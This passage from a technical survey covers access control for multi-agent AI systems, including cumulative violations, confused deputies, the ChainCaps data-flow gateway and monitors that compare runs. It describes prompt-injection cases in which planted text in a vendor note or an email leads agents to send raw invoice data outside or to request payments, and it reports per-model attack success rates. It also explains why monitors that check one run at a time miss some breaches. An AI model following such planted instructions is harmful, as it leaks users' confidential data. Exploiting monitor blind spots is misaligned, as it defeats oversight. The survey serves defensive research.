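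Checking the budget and reserving part of it must happen in one indivisible step, called an atomic reservation. Otherwise both purchasing agents could check at the same moment, find one item left, and each reserve it. Muruaga's forbidden pairs need the same protection. If one agent reads a confidential file while another sends external mail, each check may finish before the other action is recorded, so the gateway has to process such requests one at a time. Tripathi and colleagues list concurrent delegation among the cases they have yet to test.

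A reservation also has to survive uncertainty about what happened:

| Event | Reserved for agent 1 | Reserved for agent 2 | Left for the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task starts | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 reserves the item and orders it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 asks for a reservation, and the system refuses | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1's order times out | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The shop confirms that the order failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

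After the timeout, the shop may or may not have accepted the order. If the system released the reservation then, agent 2 could buy a second item. Once the shop confirms that the order failed, the parent should get the item back, which raises its available budget. A rule that budgets can only fall would forbid this increase, even though the total never exceeds what the user approved.

Agent 1 could also try again. Ordinary software makes this safe by giving the order the same identifier on every attempt, so the shop can recognise a duplicate. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan. It might choose a different model of the same product, split the order or go to another shop, and the second shop would have no record of the first order. The reservation therefore has to cover the purchase the user approved, however the agent tries to make it.

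Revoking the grant blocks new attempts but doesn't cancel an order the shop has already received. The system has to check the order's status with the shop, and until it gets an answer it should treat the item as possibly bought. Revocation is even less effective for information. It can stop further reading, but the agent may already hold copies, and nobody can recall a message that has reached its recipient.

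An agent may also receive authority from more than one person. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that can remove one delegation and let the agent keep its access as long as another valid chain of delegation remains. This protects the second person's work when the first withdraws. But if a director revokes the assistant's access to the staffing plan, the assistant may still have access through a colleague's delegation.

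## Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden result

### Reading, summarising and mailing

Suppose the director approves the staffing summary, then asks the assistant to send an outside recruiter a digest of public news about industry pay. The assistant now works under two grants in one session, and it adds the company's salaries to the digest for comparison.

| Step | What allows it | What the check can't take into account |
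|---|---|---|
| Query the salary column | The grant for the staffing summary | Where the figures go next |
| Read news articles about pay | The grant for the digest | What the assistant will combine them with |
| Write a comparison of the two | Nothing, because the model only produces text | Who will receive the text |
| Email the text to the recruiter | The grant for the digest | Where the figures came from |

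An agent's workflow can send salary figures outside the company even though every step passes its permission check. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the last action to earlier ones. A local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited account, can be recognised from the call itself.

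In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an external auditor. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary.

The steps can also belong to different agents. *MemTX* (2026) describes a credit analyst agent that reads a loan applicant's private records and writes an internal assessment. A second agent, which prepares material for an outside lending partner, then derives a risk score from the same records and marks it as shareable. Each step is reasonable by itself, and a check can detect the breach only by comparing the restrictions on the records with those on the score.

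Schneider and colleagues cite a test of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities needed more than one tool. The testers were looking for multi-tool problems, so the proportion may be lower in general.

### How this differs from a confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is misled into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at a company that sold computer time. The compiler could write to its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the file.

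*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions:

1. The user lacks a permission.
2. The deputy has it.
3. The user sends the deputy a request.
4. The deputy uses the permission as a consequence of that request.

Agents can meet these conditions without anyone calling them directly. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent but leaves out the user's read-only limit. The payment service then receives a valid credential and cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

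The recruiter's digest fails the first condition. The director may read the salaries and may write to the recruiter, so the assistant uses no permission that its user lacks. The director isn't allowed to combine the two, but a list of permissions for separate services can't prohibit a combination. Both problems can occur together, as when the recruiter plants an instruction in an article the assistant reads and so gains the use of a database permission that only the assistant and its user should have.

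In Hardy's solution, the user hands the compiler a capability for the output file, which both identifies the file and permits writing to it. A user without access to the billing file couldn't supply a capability for it. The same solution wouldn't protect the salaries, because the assistant would properly hold one capability for the staff table and another for the recruiter's address, and neither restricts what the assistant writes in the email.

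Checking the values in each tool call has the same limit. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether a policy allows the values in a call. A payment tool could therefore accept an attacker's account number as long as it had the right format. Mellafe Zuvic's proposed control compares such values with a list the operator maintains. This stops the payment but would still allow the digest, because the recruiter's address is on the list.

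In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) judge an action by its context, which includes the user's request, the steps so far, the agent's memory and the permissions of each source. They define the information an ideal check would need, such as which input caused an action, but acknowledge that perfect implementations may not exist.

### Asking a person to approve the last step

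Hossain and colleagues tested whether people notice cumulative violations when an agent asks for approval. They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval screen, 20 to each. Every volunteer judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
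| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen showed the reviewer, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the proposed email would send it to the auditor. The reviewer still had to judge whether the user had allowed this. Most of the improvement came from supplying more information. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the summary may not have helped. Half the requests were unsafe, and people who rarely see a violation may be less alert than these reviewers were.

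Even the best screen let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. A program that tracks where each file came from did better when it could block actions itself. Hossain and colleagues tested one with two small models on 120 malicious tasks each. Unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other, but each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks.

This program returns "unknown" if its record of earlier steps is incomplete, much as XACML returns "indeterminate". The tested version blocks any request that gets this result. When the researchers withheld part of the record, completion of harmless tasks fell to 76.7%. In a separate test, the full program detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, compared with 48 without the links between files and 16 without any accumulated state.

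### ChainCaps: destinations that stay with the data

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for MCP tools that attaches restrictions to data as it moves between tools. Each value, such as a query result or a web page, has a budget, which is the set of destinations it may still reach. A destination consists of an operation and a scope, such as sending mail to company addresses. A budget that includes a destination also includes every narrower one, so a value that may be mailed to any company address may be mailed to Lena Ortiz.

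When a tool *t* takes the values *x*₁ to *x*ₖ and produces *y*, the transfer rule sets the budget of the result:

```
B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(x_k)
```

*Pass*(*t*) is the widest budget that the tool's output may have. The destination rule then applies to any call that sends data or changes something. If the call has arguments *a* and needs the destination *Req*(*t*, *a*), ChainCaps allows it only if:

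```
Req(t, a) ∈ B(x)    for every value x that contributed to a
```

For the digest, suppose the summarising tool adds no restriction of its own:

| Value | Show to the director | Email to Lena Ortiz | Email to the recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary figures | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public news | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison of the two | Yes | Yes | No |

The salary figures' restriction also applies to the comparison, so ChainCaps blocks the email to the recruiter but would allow one with the same text to Lena Ortiz. In Jiang and colleagues' version of the example, the salary data may only be displayed, so a summary that combines it with public news may appear on the user's screen, but no tool may send that summary to a web address.

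Often the model writes the text itself, and ChainCaps can't determine which parts of the input the model used. ChainCaps therefore limits whatever the model produces to a context budget, which is the intersection of the budgets of everything the model has read. This is safe but strict. Once the assistant has read the salaries, ChainCaps would block even a digest of only public news. The company can avoid this by running the two tasks in separate sessions. On a set of difficult harmless tasks, resetting the context budget between tasks cut wrongful blocks from 45% to 20%.

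The Most Restrictive Set algorithm also carries a restriction through a whole session, but as a single data class. One class can't express "Lena Ortiz but not the recruiter" unless somebody creates a class for that combination. With *m* independent destinations there are 2^*m* combinations, so ten destinations would need 1,024 classes, while a budget needs only ten yes-or-no entries.

Sometimes the company will want to release a result that its budget forbids, such as an average salary for a published survey. ChainCaps allows this with a signed token that works only once, for one destination and for data with one particular history.

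### The non-amplification theorem

Let *Init*(*o*) be the budget that a source *o*, such as the staff table, gives its data at the start. Jiang and colleagues' theorem covers any call that ChainCaps allows without a release token:

```
Req(t, a) ∈ Init(o)    for every source o that contributed to a
```

Data starts with its source's budget, and the transfer rule only intersects budgets, so no step can add a destination. The final call can pass the destination rule only if its destination was in the initial budget of every source of the data it sends. Summarising, translating or merging the salary figures any number of times cannot make the recruiter an allowed destination.

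The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Every relevant call goes through the gateway, and the gateway can observe the movement of data that it is meant to control.
- The tool descriptions, called manifests, correctly identify the sources and destinations of data.
- The tool servers behave as their manifests describe.

It also doesn't address covert channels or information that influences a model through hidden state. The assumptions resemble those Zhou and Zhang need to check containment.

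### What the tests found

Jiang and colleagues ran 82 tasks three times each on five models, with and without ChainCaps. Of these tasks, 56 included an attack meant to move restricted data somewhere it shouldn't go. The other 26 were ordinary tasks that used several tools, and every model completed all of them without ChainCaps.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without ChainCaps | Attacks that succeeded with it | Harmless tasks completed with it |
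|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0% | 96% |

The researchers chose tasks that focus on this kind of failure, so the rates don't measure how often it happens in everyday use. Most of the remaining successes involved either planted instructions or scripts and shell commands, whose effects the gateway can't fully observe. The checks added a median of 0.13 milliseconds to each call.

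These results used carefully written manifests. In a separate comparison, Jiang and colleagues varied their quality:

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

The two lower blocking rates are exact elevenths, so the comparison may have used as few as 11 attacks. The drop is still large, and naive manifests did badly on both measures. A manifest that leaves the staff table unrestricted lets the salaries go to the recruiter, and one that restricts the wrong source blocks useful mail. Both errors are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that data never gains destinations beyond those someone assigned to its source.

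### Rules that compare two runs

ChainCaps follows data from a source to a destination. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies a breach that can happen even when the message contains no forbidden data. For example, a user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share when the user is free or busy. The assistant can also read why the user is busy, but it must not use the reason to choose times.

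| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find a meeting time | Find a meeting time |
| Free times | Include slots 10 and 11 | Include slots 10 and 11 |
| Reason another slot is busy | An ordinary meeting | A confidential interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

Both messages offer a free slot and mention nothing private. But if the runs differ only in the interview, the offer depends on it, and someone who knows how the assistant behaves could learn about the interview from the offer.

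Pandey and colleagues write the purpose rule as a condition on every pair of runs, *t* and *t*′:

```
if    low(t) = low(t′)  and  D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′))
then  α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))
```

Here *low* is the task and other ordinary inputs, and *hi* is the sensitive context. *D* selects the part of that context the agent may use, in this case whether each slot is free. *obs* is what the agent discloses, and α keeps the features that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered and the recipient. Two runs with the same task and the same authorised context must therefore make the same disclosure.

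The argument that a check on single runs can't enforce this rule has four steps:

1. Breaking the rule takes two runs that match in their task and authorised context but differ in what they disclose.
2. A single run can't break it, because a run always makes the same disclosure as itself.
3. A monitor that sees one run at a time raises a false alarm whenever it flags a run that complies by itself.
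4. Every run complies by itself, so a monitor that never raises a false alarm can never flag anything. It therefore detects no breach.

The third step holds even if the assistant in run B did use the interview, although flagging that run would then seem correct. An assistant that always offers slot 11 would produce the same run without using the interview, so a monitor with access only to this run would have to treat both assistants alike. A more intelligent monitor couldn't tell them apart either, because the run doesn't contain the necessary evidence.

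Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models as judges in ten scheduling scenarios, with three trials of each. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked a breach, and the ninth blocked 3 of 30. When they saw both runs together, eight models detected all 30 breaches, and Llama-4-Maverick detected 17.

The result doesn't show that agents often leak information this way. Pandey and colleagues found no such leak by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 80 scheduling trials, which puts the rate below 3.7% with 95% confidence. Their first analysis reported a leak, but the program was counting a word that happened to vary between messages offering the same slots. A monitor that compares runs can therefore still report false breaches if α is badly defined.

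Random choices cause another difficulty, because an assistant that picks any free slot at random will sometimes offer different slots in matching runs without revealing anything. For such agents, Pandey and colleagues require that the probability of each offer does not depend on the private reason. Comparing many runs can provide evidence about whether it does, but no finite number of runs can settle this with certainty for every possible agent.

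### Accepting false alarms, comparing runs or withholding the reason

According to Pandey and colleagues, a company that wants to detect these breaches has three choices:

- It can accept false alarms, for example by blocking every message after the assistant has read a private reason. ChainCaps's context budget would have this effect if the reasons had a restrictive budget.
- It can audit the assistant offline, using many test runs that differ only in the private reasons.
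- It can compare runs while the assistant is working. None of the six existing safeguards that Pandey and colleagues surveyed does this.

The company can also prevent the breach by withholding the reasons and giving the assistant only a list of free and busy slots, so that its message can't depend on anything else. Pandey and colleagues note that this may take an extra run and that the assistant loses any help the reasons would have given. For example, it couldn't avoid offering a time right after a funeral. For the staffing summary, the equivalent is the query that returns only team totals.

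A stricter rule can sometimes make the comparison unnecessary. If the company requires the assistant to offer the earliest free slot, a check on one run can catch an offer of slot 11 when slot 10 was free. Pandey and colleagues' impossibility result applies only when the purpose leaves the agent some freedom in what it discloses. This rule removes that freedom, but it also rejects some harmless offers. This approach suits a calendar better than a written summary, which has too many acceptable wordings to prescribe one.

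### A breach that one run can reveal

Many cumulative violations don't require comparing runs. Pandey and colleagues also gave agents a calendar task in which each disclosure was allowed but the total could exceed what the user had consented to. They ran it 60 times under each of three conditions:

| Guard | Breaches by Qwen3-30B | Breaches by Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
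| Checks each action against the stated purpose | 20 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Tracks the total disclosed against the consent limit | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be chance. Checking the purpose of each action did little because every disclosure served the purpose and only the total exceeded the limit. The guard that tracked the total stopped every breach and blocked none of the 120 control runs. Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the danger also depends on the model.

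A company should therefore find out what evidence a rule needs before choosing a monitor. A running total is enough to enforce a limit on disclosure, and a complete record of where data came from is enough to keep salary figures from the recruiter. Parkinson and colleagues describe their lasting session properties as only an approximation of such a record, because the properties can't track data that the agent passes to an unrelated person or program. The researchers also assume that the system discards the session's memory when the session ends.

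### Access through another agent's permissions

An agent can cause the disclosure of data it has no permission to read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that asks a more privileged agent to act for it, and the second agent treats the request as a legitimate instruction. This is a confused deputy problem in which both parties are agents. In systems that let agents start other agents, the first agent could also start one that has the permission it lacks.

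Limiting each agent to the permissions shared by everyone in its chain of delegation prevents both, provided the system treats the request as delegation. This limit doesn't help when an agent's role is to approve access. Suppose a help-desk agent can't query the staff table, which contains salaries, but can approve other agents' requests to do so. It never passes on a permission of its own, and the salaries don't appear in a list of what it can read. But its authority includes the effect of its approvals. For the same reason, Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether O'Hara could change the access list as well as read the file.

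Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes searching for such cases with a graph of which agents can influence each other. One agent may influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. A separate list records which approvals give access to which resources. Two combinations are dangerous:

| Combination | Example |
|---|---|
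| The approver can influence the agent that gains access | The help-desk agent approves a reporting agent's access to the salaries, then writes the instructions it follows |
| The agent that gains access can influence the approver | The reporting agent writes the evidence that the help-desk agent uses to decide |

Parisel calls the first authorization composition and the second decision manipulation. To keep the graph manageable, it includes an influence only if the resources involved are far enough apart in the organisation:

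```
distance = sensitivity × 2^−(2D + 1)
```

*D* is the depth, in the organisation's hierarchy, of the smallest unit that contains both resources. The sensitivity factor runs from 1 to 2.

In Parisel's example, a requesting agent in finance writes the evidence for a decision agent. The requesting agent can also write a market-risk report, and the decision agent can read an engineering policy. The smallest unit containing both is at depth 1, so the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or 0.21875. This just meets the chosen threshold, and the graph shows decision manipulation. Each agent is within its own limit of 0.5, so checking them separately would miss the problem.

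This filter can miss an agent's influence over its own approval. If the decision agent loses its permission to read the engineering policy, the largest remaining distance is 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.055. The filter then removes the influence from the graph and the warning disappears, although the requesting agent still writes the evidence for its own approval. A company using this method should check every approval relationship, whatever the distance. Parisel presents a warning as a reason to review the arrangement, because the model doesn't show that any data moved or account for when each action happens.

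Restricting what an approver can write doesn't remove the approver's influence either. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer contains almost no information, but it can determine whether confidential data leaves the organisation. The workflow should accept a "yes" only from someone with a grant to approve the release, or from a decision procedure that such a person has authorised.
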